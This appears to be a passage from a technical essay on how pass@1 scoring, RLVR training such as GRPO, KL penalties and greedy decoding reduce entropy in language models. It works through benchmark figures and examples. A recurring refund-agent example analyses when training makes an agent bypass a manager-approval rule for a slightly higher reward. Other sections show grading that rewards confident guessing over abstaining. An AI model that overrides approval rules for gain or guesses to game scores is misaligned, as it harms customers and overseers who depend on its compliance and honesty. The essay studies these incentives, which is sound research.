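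When the right answer is uncertain, pass@1 rewards a policy that maximizes the probability of passing. Even if the credences were 0.505 for answer A and 0.495 for answer B, the best policy would say A every time. The probability of passing may or may not track anything else of value.

Following so small a lead gains only half a percentage point, since always saying A would score 0.505 and tossing a coin would score 0.500. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared two versions of one model on five sets of about 100 business tasks. Even with repeated runs of the same tasks, the difference between the versions had a standard error of 0.8 to 1.2 points in each set. Someone choosing between finished models on a test of that size would be unlikely to notice half a point. Training may pick up smaller differences, because it adjusts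 a model over a very large number of graded attempts.

### What the average hides

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 0.90 even if one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If all eight attempts at a task must succeed (pass^8), the first agent scores 0.43 and the second scores 0.90. If one success in eight attempts is enough (pass@8), the first scores almost exactly 1 and the second still scores 0.90.

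These agents are the two extremes. For an average success rate a, pass^k lies between a^k and a, and pass@k lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)^k. Pass@1 is always a. With one run per task, both agents would pass about 90 tasks in 100, and the results would not show which was which. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely report how many runs their scores are based on.

Similar pairs exist among current models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs each of eleven models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had a pass@1 of 0.29, but GLM-5.2 had a pass^8 of 0.16 and Kimi K3 had 0.00. More than half of GLM-5.2's successes therefore came from tasks it never failed, while Kimi K3 had almost no such tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest pass@1 of the eleven, at 0.28, but its pass^8 of 0.18 tied for third with Grok 4.6, whose pass@1 was 0.47.

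*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found a similar change in rankings over 20 runs of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 (58.3%) and second on pass^20 (46.9%). Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. The pass^20 figures are a little high because the method gives a credit of 0.36, instead of zero, for a task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20.

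The three scores also reward different improvements. Suppose a developer raises the success rate on one task by one percentage point. Pass@1 for that task rises by one point whatever the starting rate. If the rate goes from 90% to 91%, pass^8 rises by four points and pass@8 hardly changes. If it goes from 10% to 11%, pass@8 rises by nearly four points and pass^8 hardly changes. A developer competing on pass^8 therefore gains most from working on tasks that the agent almost always gets right, while one competing on pass@8 gains most from tasks it almost always gets wrong.

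*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this weighting in training. Training for pass@k gives most weight to the problems with the lowest success rates and very little to those the model usually solves. This can lower pass@1, because changes that help with the hard problems may make the model worse at the others.

None of these scores shows how an agent varies when it fails. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, therefore adds *verdict agreement*, the share of cases in which every run reaches the same verdict, right or wrong. It equals pass^k plus the share of cases in which all runs reach the same wrong verdict. Verdict agreement is a much closer measure of decision entropy than pass^k, because an agent with low entropy scores well on it even if its judgment is poor. Repeating the same wrong verdict does not raise an agent's pass@1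 score.

### Guessing and abstaining

An uncertain model can say that it doesn't know instead of choosing A or B, but right-or-wrong grading gives that response zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

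"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its lead author, Adam Kalai, as an example. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. That is too low to justify stating it, but under right-or-wrong grading its expected score is still higher than that of abstaining. When asked for the date and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't discourage that inconsistency, because if all dates seem equally likely, naming a new one each time has the same expected score as always naming the same one.

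Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may give partial credit for abstaining. Requests for clarification usually earn no credit either, so an agent that asks what a vague instruction means can score lower than one that guesses.

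*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same group, gives an example of this affecting a comparison between models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

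The paper also tests a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Decision entropy serves here as a warning sign, much as semantic entropy does in other methods. The precaution reduced errors for all four models. It also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out.

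A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and scoring it as follows: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With confidence p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. With credence 0.6 in A, answering A is worth 0.20 at the lowest of these thresholds, so the model should answer. At a threshold of 0.75 it is worth −0.60, and the model should abstain.

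Stating the scoring rule in the question lets a model adjust to it. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the models were told how they would be scored, because it then guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty.

Randomness still doesn't help, because the score is linear in the policy. The best policy does the same thing every time, although that may now mean abstaining.

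A *proper scoring rule* scores a stated probability instead of a bare answer, and the expected score is best when that probability equals the agent's real credence. In the Brier score, for example, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A is right and 0 if it isn't. With credence 0.6 in A, an agent that states 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, and one that states 100% has an expected penalty of 0.40. The best policy therefore reports 60% on every run, expressing its uncertainty without varying its answers.

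The incentive is different when a proper scoring rule applies to the policy's own probabilities, as in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the two-answer example, the expected loss is lowest when the model says A with probability 0.6, which leaves 0.67 nats of entropy. Kalai and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training leads to calibration, where the model's probabilities match how often things occur. A language model therefore finishes pretraining with randomness that roughly reflects its uncertainty, and pass@1 rewards removing that randomness.

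Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to reward models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" made models give significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave admitting uncertainty the same reward as answering correctly. Qwen3-8B, a small model, then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in the factual dataset PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

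That second result also shows how far a trained model can be from the policy its reward favours. If abstaining always earns full marks, answering can never earn more, so a perfect maximizer of this reward has no reason to answer anything. Qwen3-8B still answered nearly half the questions and got most of those wrong.

### Better outcomes above the pass mark

A right-or-wrong score has only two levels, so improving an output that already passes doesn't raise its score. In the opening example, the options worth 1.01 and 1.00 might both pass, and pass@1 would then give no reason to prefer the better one.

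*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a benchmark can discard this information. Each attempt at one of its 300 agent tasks gets a score between 0 and 1, based on how much of the task the agent completed and how well it recovered from tool failures. An attempt passes if its score exceeds 0.75, so scores of 0.76 and 0.99 count the same for Pass@3 and Pass^3, the benchmark's versions of pass@k and pass^k. The difference between them shows up only in the average score, which the benchmark also reports. Among 14 models tested on the text-based tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Pass^3, though the gaps were small.

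The same goes for the refund agent if the checker tests only whether the customer got the money. If waiting for the manager and splitting the refund are both certain to pass, pass@1 gives no credit for closing the ticket sooner, so it doesn't favour the split. A low-entropy policy therefore isn't necessarily a maximizer of outcomes, because an agent can score perfectly while ignoring every gain above the pass mark.

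But suppose the manager sometimes replies too late, so that waiting passes 97% of the time and splitting passes 98% of the time. The best policy for pass@1 then splits every refund, because any increase in the chance of passing raises the expected score by the same amount. Pass@1 scores all passing results equally, which removes the incentive to pursue a slightly better result but not the incentive to pursue a slightly better chance of passing.

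A checker can remove this incentive by testing whether the agent followed the rule. Claw-Eval has 125 rules forbidding specific actions across 86 of its tasks, and an attempt that breaks one scores zero. If a similar rule prohibited splitting refunds, splitting would always fail and waiting would be the best policy.

Pass marks can also encourage risk-taking. An agent might have a safe method that always scores 0.70 and a risky one that scores 0.80 half the time and 0.20 otherwise. The safe method has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.50, but if the pass mark is 0.75, it never passes and the risky method passes half the time. Pass@1 therefore rewards always choosing the risky method, which is a deterministic policy with highly variable results.

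Some benchmarks instead use scores with no upper limit, such as money earned, and these do reward every further gain.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often don't train on the score alone. They add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy π for moving away from a reference model π0, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The size of the move is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

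KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)]

which is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then aims to maximize the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has a single best policy. In the notation of Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, it is

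π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Each output's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Two outputs with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the factor is exp(1/β) for every correct output and 1 for every wrong one. If the reference model is right half the time, the best policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1, 99.3% at β = 0.2 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct. Sampling from the reference model and throwing away every wrong output gives the same distribution. This distribution is also the closest to the reference model among policies that are never wrong.

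Suppose the reference model for the refund agent has 1,000 ways of granting a late refund and 1,000 ways of refusing it, all equally likely. Its text entropy is 7.6 nats and its decision entropy is 0.69. If only refusals are correct, the limiting policy never grants the refund but keeps all 1,000 refusals equally likely. Its decision entropy falls to zero, but its text entropy falls only to 6.9 nats.

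With graded rewards, by contrast, the formula is the softmax rule with β as the temperature, except that each option is also weighted by its probability under the reference model. If two options start out equally likely, a reward lead of 0.01 has the same effect as in the earlier softmax table. With a weak enough penalty, even that small lead makes the best policy nearly always pick the higher-reward option, as a hard maximizer would.

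Uncertainty has a similar effect even when the checker gives only 0 or 1. In the two-answer example, the model can't predict the checker's score, so the expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 replace r. If the reference model outputs A 60% of the time, the best policy outputs A 65% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.1, approaching 100% as β falls further. Correct outputs stay varied only to the extent that the model can tell they are correct.

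Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty. Without it, the objective scores all mixtures of correct outputs equally, so how much variety remains depends on the training process, and in practice it is often very little.

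## What training for single-attempt success does to entropy

RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, yet models trained this way usually lose much of the variety in their outputs. This happens mainly because the training updates favour outputs that are already common, which aren't necessarily the best ones. How the updates work therefore matters for the argument about maximizers.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

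The usual RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, it samples a group of answers from the current policy, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a mark of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer's *advantage* is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. All the correct answers in a group have the same advantage.

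Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. A group of eight then contains 3.2 algebraic solutions and 0.8 geometric ones on average. Each solution makes its own method more likely, so algebra gets four times as much reinforcement. The next group probably contains even more algebra, and the gap widens again. Lochab and colleagues show that each update changes the logarithm of the ratio between two correct solutions' probabilities by an average of

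η A⁺ K [π(y₁) − π(y₂)]

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer, K is the size of the group, and π(y₁) and π(y₂) are the two probabilities. The more common solution pulls ahead, and for a given advantage it does so faster as its lead grows.

Once geometry's probability falls to 1%, about 92% of groups contain no geometric solution. Those groups don't reinforce geometry, and it loses probability as algebra gains. Eventually the model practically never tries it. Even if the two methods start with equal probability, chance gives one of them more samples, and training then amplifies that lead. Lochab and colleagues confirmed each step in a simulation with three correct outputs, which was small enough for them to see the entire policy. When the outputs started with equal probability, an arbitrary one came to dominate.

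Here, training reduces the entropy over methods. In mathematics, both methods give the same final answer, so decision entropy over answers need not change. For an agent, different methods usually mean different actions, so decision entropy falls too.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which a policy chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. It proves that, without a KL penalty, both GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, train the policy to always choose the same good option. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their original proportions, so the policy can't end up more varied than it began.

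Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, can also reduce variety, as reinforcement learning does. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of a set of school mathematics problems from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. As fine-tuning went on, the responses contained fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and their overall meanings became more alike. The number of distinct final answers is close to a measure of decision entropy.

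### Whether the objective itself is to blame

Lochab and colleagues blame a combination of an indifferent objective and random sampling. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the objective of maximizing expected reward is enough by itself. They remove sampling from the picture and assume that training follows the exact gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. For two outcomes with probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j (here, reward minus the policy's average reward), they derive

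d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If both outcomes are correct, their advantages are equal and the right-hand side is a(p_i − p_j). This is the same drift that Lochab and colleagues found, so the two accounts share the same central mechanism. They differ on whether it needs sampling noise, and the equation shows that it doesn't. Suppose a policy starts with 30% algebra, 20% geometry and 50% errors, with all errors treated as one outcome. By the time errors have fallen to 1%, the equation gives roughly 82% algebra and 17% geometry, so the ratio of algebra to geometry has risen from 3:2 to almost 5:1 without any sampling noise.

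Sampling noise also breaks exact ties, and it can effectively eliminate a rare solution by repeatedly leaving it out of the sampled groups. Sampling many more answers per problem would reduce both effects, but the underlying drift would remain.

The drift toward a collapsed policy depends on the optimization method as well as the objective. The objective gives every mixture of correct answers the same score, so a policy that collapses onto one correct answer scores no higher than one that spreads across several. Under natural policy gradient, the change in an answer's logit (its score before the softmax) depends only on its advantage and no longer on its probability. The logits of two equally good answers then rise by the same amount, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

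Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. They tested this on a grid with four equally good regions and measured the spread over final positions, a form of decision entropy. GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version of GRPO covered all four. In theory, the corrected policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Given options worth 1.01 and 1.00, it would take the better one 50.2% of the time, while a reward maximizer would always take it.

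Uncorrected training doesn't reliably produce a maximizer either. Suppose the refund agent begins by splitting refunds 5% of the time, waiting for the manager 45% of the time and failing the other 50%. Splitting is worth 1.01, waiting 1.00 and failure nothing. In the equation, the term for waiting is about 0.22 and the term for splitting about 0.03, so training initially favors waiting, although it is worth slightly less. Exact training would eventually reverse this, because once failures had disappeared, only the 0.01 difference in value would remain. But with groups of eight, splitting may be too rare by then to appear in the samples.

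But if splitting does appear, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, only relative differences within the group count. In a group with seven rewards of 1.00 and one of 1.01, the best answer has an advantage of 2.6, the same as if it had passed and the other seven had failed. A graded reward can therefore turn a tiny lead that right-or-wrong marks would miss into a large update. Whether the final low-entropy policy waits or splits depends on the reward, the agent's early habits and which actions it happens to sample.

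### How early entropy falls

The best-known measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models (models that had only been pretrained) from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used four algorithms, including GRPO, and by default no KL penalty. They measured text entropy, averaged per token.

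Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then kept drifting towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is 1 when entropy reaches zero, accuracy on this curve can never exceed b − a. With models from the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 15% of a run and predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 points in coding. They describe this as the model trading entropy for reward.

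Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. A very small share of tokens accounts for most of the effect. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Entropy per token ended at 0.015 in the first model and 0.88 in the second. Rewarding success therefore narrows the policy, while penalizing failure spreads probability over the alternatives.

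Some of the change in entropy does not come from rewarding success. Most of these algorithms use *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the clipping limits shift text entropy even when rewards are random. A developer can therefore lower a model's entropy by accident through the clipping settings, without any pressure from users or benchmarks.

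The curve isn't a general law, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Jin and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy hovered around that level while accuracy on competition problems kept rising, and accuracy ended higher than in the run without the bonus. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives on two sizes of model and found that entropy didn't predict which objective would be most accurate. One objective drove text entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, and the larger model still solved 71% of MATH500, a standard test. Yu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between objectives mean little.

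Yu and colleagues explain why total entropy is such a poor guide. If a model passes with probability p, the entropy of its complete responses equals

H(pass or fail) + p H(responses that pass) + (1 − p) H(responses that fail)

Suppose a model passes half the time, with 100 equally likely correct responses and 10,000 equally likely wrong ones. Its text entropy is 7.6 nats. If training removes every wrong response and leaves the correct ones equally likely, entropy falls to 4.6 nats without reducing the variety of correct responses.

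In experiments by Yu and colleagues, all 12 trained models had higher entropy per token in failed responses than in successful ones, so removing failures would by itself lower the average. But when the researchers grouped valid solutions by method, every trained model with enough data to assess also used a narrower range of methods than before training. Falling text entropy during RLVR therefore usually reflects both fewer errors and less variety among correct solutions.

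### Better at one attempt, worse at many

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly on mathematics but also on coding and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

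A model that tries 128 answers may get one right by luck, which could explain such a result. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models could solve. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound argument.

Pass@k doesn't measure entropy, but the result has a plausible interpretation. If a problem has one right answer and the model rarely finds it, concentrating the policy usually means settling on a wrong answer, so the model becomes more consistent but fails the problem every time.

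Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found these losses on problems the base model rarely solved. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on a set of olympiad-level problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop was small overall, but it was 39 points on problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time yet could probably solve within 256 attempts. When none of the eight answers sampled for a problem is correct, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. Updates from easier problems still change the shared parameters, so the model can lose its rare correct answers before training reinforces them.

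Zhou then kept the policy close to the base model on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and trained normally on the rest. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, so the decline in coverage is avoidable, at least in this setting. On the easier MATH500 problems, plain GRPO raised pass@256 slightly.

Other results show that RLVR can also expand what a model can do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training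 needs some outside structure to make progress on problems where no sampled answer is right.

Scale and the length of training may also matter. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, far larger than those in the other experiments. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar view among researchers, that RLVR mostly sharpens a model on problems it can already solve but may produce new abilities on problems just beyond its reach.

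The narrowing can also spread to tasks outside the training data. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions about format and content. The average single-attempt score rose from 22.7% to 29.8%, but the share of prompts with at least one fully successful response in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 70.4%. After training, the model was less likely to find a compliant response when its usual approach failed.

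### Rewarding low entropy directly

If consistency and accuracy go together, a model might improve simply by becoming more certain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RENT, a method that rewards only low per-token entropy in the model's text, without checking whether its answers are right.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average covers five benchmarks, one of which is the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

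| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer format | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Random | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Low text entropy | 57.7% | 27.0% |

About a third of the gain from rewarding low entropy also appeared when the reward was random or depended only on the answer's format. The remaining gain suggests that certainty is a useful signal. Rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer, which acts directly on decision entropy, worked about as well as rewarding low text entropy on four of the five benchmarks. The difference in the averages comes from the fifth, AIME, which has only 30 problems.

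Another reason for caution is that Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, though without showing the model the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model improved only from 90.6% to 91.1%, while a weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved from 38.1% to 49.2%.

These methods work when a model's most common answer is usually right. Making a model fully consistent raises its score on a problem from 60% to 100% if it already gives the right answer 60% of the time, but lowers its score from 40% to zero if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy was most closely related to the entropy of the last few tokens, where the final answer usually appears, and had little connection with certainty about the wording of earlier steps.

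### Lower entropy and overconfidence

Reducing entropy can also damage the signal these methods depend on. Jin and colleagues compared the average probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a weaker indicator of whether it was right.

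They then varied the pressure on text entropy. Overconfidence got worse when training pushed entropy down and eased when training held it up. Across four settings, the lower the entropy, the poorer the calibration. This is good evidence of a link, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Lower entropy also raises token probabilities almost by definition, so the narrowing gap between right and wrong responses is the more informative finding.

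The finding by Jin and colleagues doesn't necessarily conflict with the Princeton result that newer models' stated confidence matches their success rates better. Jin and colleagues measured token probabilities, while the Princeton group asked agents how confident they were. A model could learn to report its confidence accurately even as its token probabilities became less informative. But token probabilities matter to a business that relies on repeated samples to catch errors, because they determine how often a wrong answer changes when the model tries again.

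### Whether developers should keep entropy up

Once a policy stops varying its answers, training can't find better ones, so developers have a reason to preserve entropy even if they care only about pass@1. Cui and colleagues tested a method, KL-Cov, that applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens whose updates reduce entropy most.

On Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov averaged 52.2% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for plain GRPO. The gains were largest on the hardest tests. On the 2024 AIME, for example, KL-Cov scored 36.8% and GRPO 21.8%. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did at the point where GRPO's entropy levelled off. Simpler ways of preserving entropy worked less well. A general entropy bonus had little effect at low settings and made entropy rise uncontrollably at a high one, while a KL penalty on every token kept entropy stable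 but reduced accuracy.

Later comparisons are less favourable to KL-Cov. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests it alongside the paper's own method, and Jin and colleagues tested it alongside theirs. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The groups used different benchmarks and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

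| Source | Model | Plain GRPO | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 52.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 49.2% |

The gains Xu and colleagues found may not come from entropy. Plain GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the policy. When Xu and colleagues made only one update per batch, GRPO averaged 50.1% on both models, matching KL-Cov on one and beating it on the other. Text entropy still collapsed to nearly zero within about 50 steps, at least on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where they tracked it.

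Preserving entropy on top of that change still helped. Xu and colleagues' new method strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two roughly balance. It averaged 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.9% on Qwen3-4B, about two points more than GRPO with one update per batch. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which probably makes all the figures a little too high.

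In Jin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a single attempt hardly depended on entropy. Two of the most accurate methods averaged 45.7% and 45.5%, although one had eleven times the text entropy of the other. Entropy mattered more for repeated attempts. KL-Cov scored lower than plain GRPO on one attempt, but with 64 attempts it solved 74.4% of problems, while GRPO solved 71.3%.

Methods that preserve a variety of solutions show a similar pattern. Lochab and colleagues penalized uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to ten points and left pass@1 about the same. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late version of a fine-tuned model. The combined model had the accuracy of the later version and much of the variety of the earlier one, and it learned more from subsequent reinforcement learning.

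A developer who wants a high pass@1 therefore has some reason to keep entropy up during training, especially in long runs on hard problems where the model can still find better solutions. That reason weakens as the model runs out of them. It also gives the developer no motive to release a model that varies its decisions. The KL-Cov comparisons measure only text entropy, which a model can keep while giving the same final answer every time. The developer can also remove any variety needed for exploration once exploration is over.

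It's unclear how far the makers of leading models do this, since they keep their training methods secret and most published experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. But pressure to raise pass@1 doesn't consistently favor low entropy throughout training.

### How fixed a released model's results are

Scores for a finished model give a rough idea of where training ends up. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites such as online shops and forums. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, completed 65.3% of the benchmark's tasks on a single attempt and 72.4% at least once in four attempts.

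If Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed 98.5% of them at least once in four attempts. Its actual score was lower because it nearly always completed or nearly always failed most tasks. If both scores describe the same four attempts, it succeeded about 90% of the time on the tasks that it completed at least once. For one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the equivalent figure over five attempts is 65%.

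The two scores also imply that all four attempts succeeded on between 44% and 63% of tasks. The share is closer to 44% if the failures were spread thinly over many tasks, and closer to 63% if they were concentrated in a few. A customer whose task was among the 27.6% that failed all four times would gain little from asking a fifth time.

These figures measure outcomes, not decision entropy. They also can't show that reinforcement learning made the results so consistent across attempts, because there is no score for the model before that training. The results may be consistent because some tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond its ability. Still, repeated attempts can help little when results follow this pattern, which is the expected effect of training for single-attempt success.

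## What greedy and low-temperature decoding do

A buyer who wants less variation doesn't necessarily need a differently trained model. Until recently, most developers let customers turn the temperature down to zero. This makes a model more repeatable by favouring whatever it was already most likely to do, which may not be the best option.

### The most probable output

Temperature works on one token at a time. At T = 0.5, for example, a 60:40 split between two tokens becomes 36:16, or about 69:31. The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so a low temperature produces good decisions only if training has already made them likely.

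Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A has two equally likely continuations, so each of those complete outputs has a probability of 0.30. B leads to one continuation 90% of the time, which makes that output the most probable overall, at 0.36. Greedy decoding never produces it because it always picks A first. Sampling at T = 0.5 also makes this output less likely, lowering its probability from 0.36 to 0.30. Applying the same temperature to whole outputs rather than individual tokens would raise it to 0.42.

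Greedy decoding can settle on the decision that the model makes less often. Suppose the refund agent refuses a late refund 60% of the time, and its refusals open with six different words, each with a probability of 0.1. It approves the refund the other 40% of the time, always opening with "Good". Greedy decoding picks "Good" because it is the most probable first word, so the agent approves every late refund and decision entropy falls to zero.

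### A strong habit and a small gain

The case that matters most for the argument about maximizers is one where breaking a rule pays slightly better than following it. Suppose the refund agent has a $120 refund to process. Before reinforcement learning, it waits for the manager's approval 90% of the time and splits the refund 10% of the time. Training then gives a reward of 1.00 for waiting and 1.01 for splitting, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Under the formula for the best policy with such a penalty, the odds of splitting rather than waiting become

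(0.1 / 0.9) × exp(0.01 / β)

At β = 0.1 the exponential is only 1.11, so the trained agent splits 10.9% of refunds, hardly more than before. If a single token determines the choice, decoding at temperature T raises the odds of splitting to the power 1/T. The table shows how often the agent then splits the refund.

| β in training | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
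| 0.01 | 23.2% | 8.4% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 45.1% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 0.004 | 57.5% | 64.7% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The greedy choice flips when the exponential reaches 9, which cancels the original 9:1 odds in favor of the rule. This happens at β = 0.01 / ln 9, or about 0.0046. The greedy agent always splits below this value, and above it always follows the rule and gives up the extra hundredth.

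Turning down the temperature can't move that threshold. The logarithm of the odds is

(1/T) × [ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.01 / β]

where the first term in the brackets is the habit and the second is the gain. Lowering β enlarges only the gain, while lowering T enlarges both by the same factor, so whichever was larger stays larger. In the introduction's softmax table, the scores were the values of the options, and a low temperature therefore produced a maximizer. A language model's scores also contain its habits, and at β = 0.1 the habit is 22 times as large as the gain.

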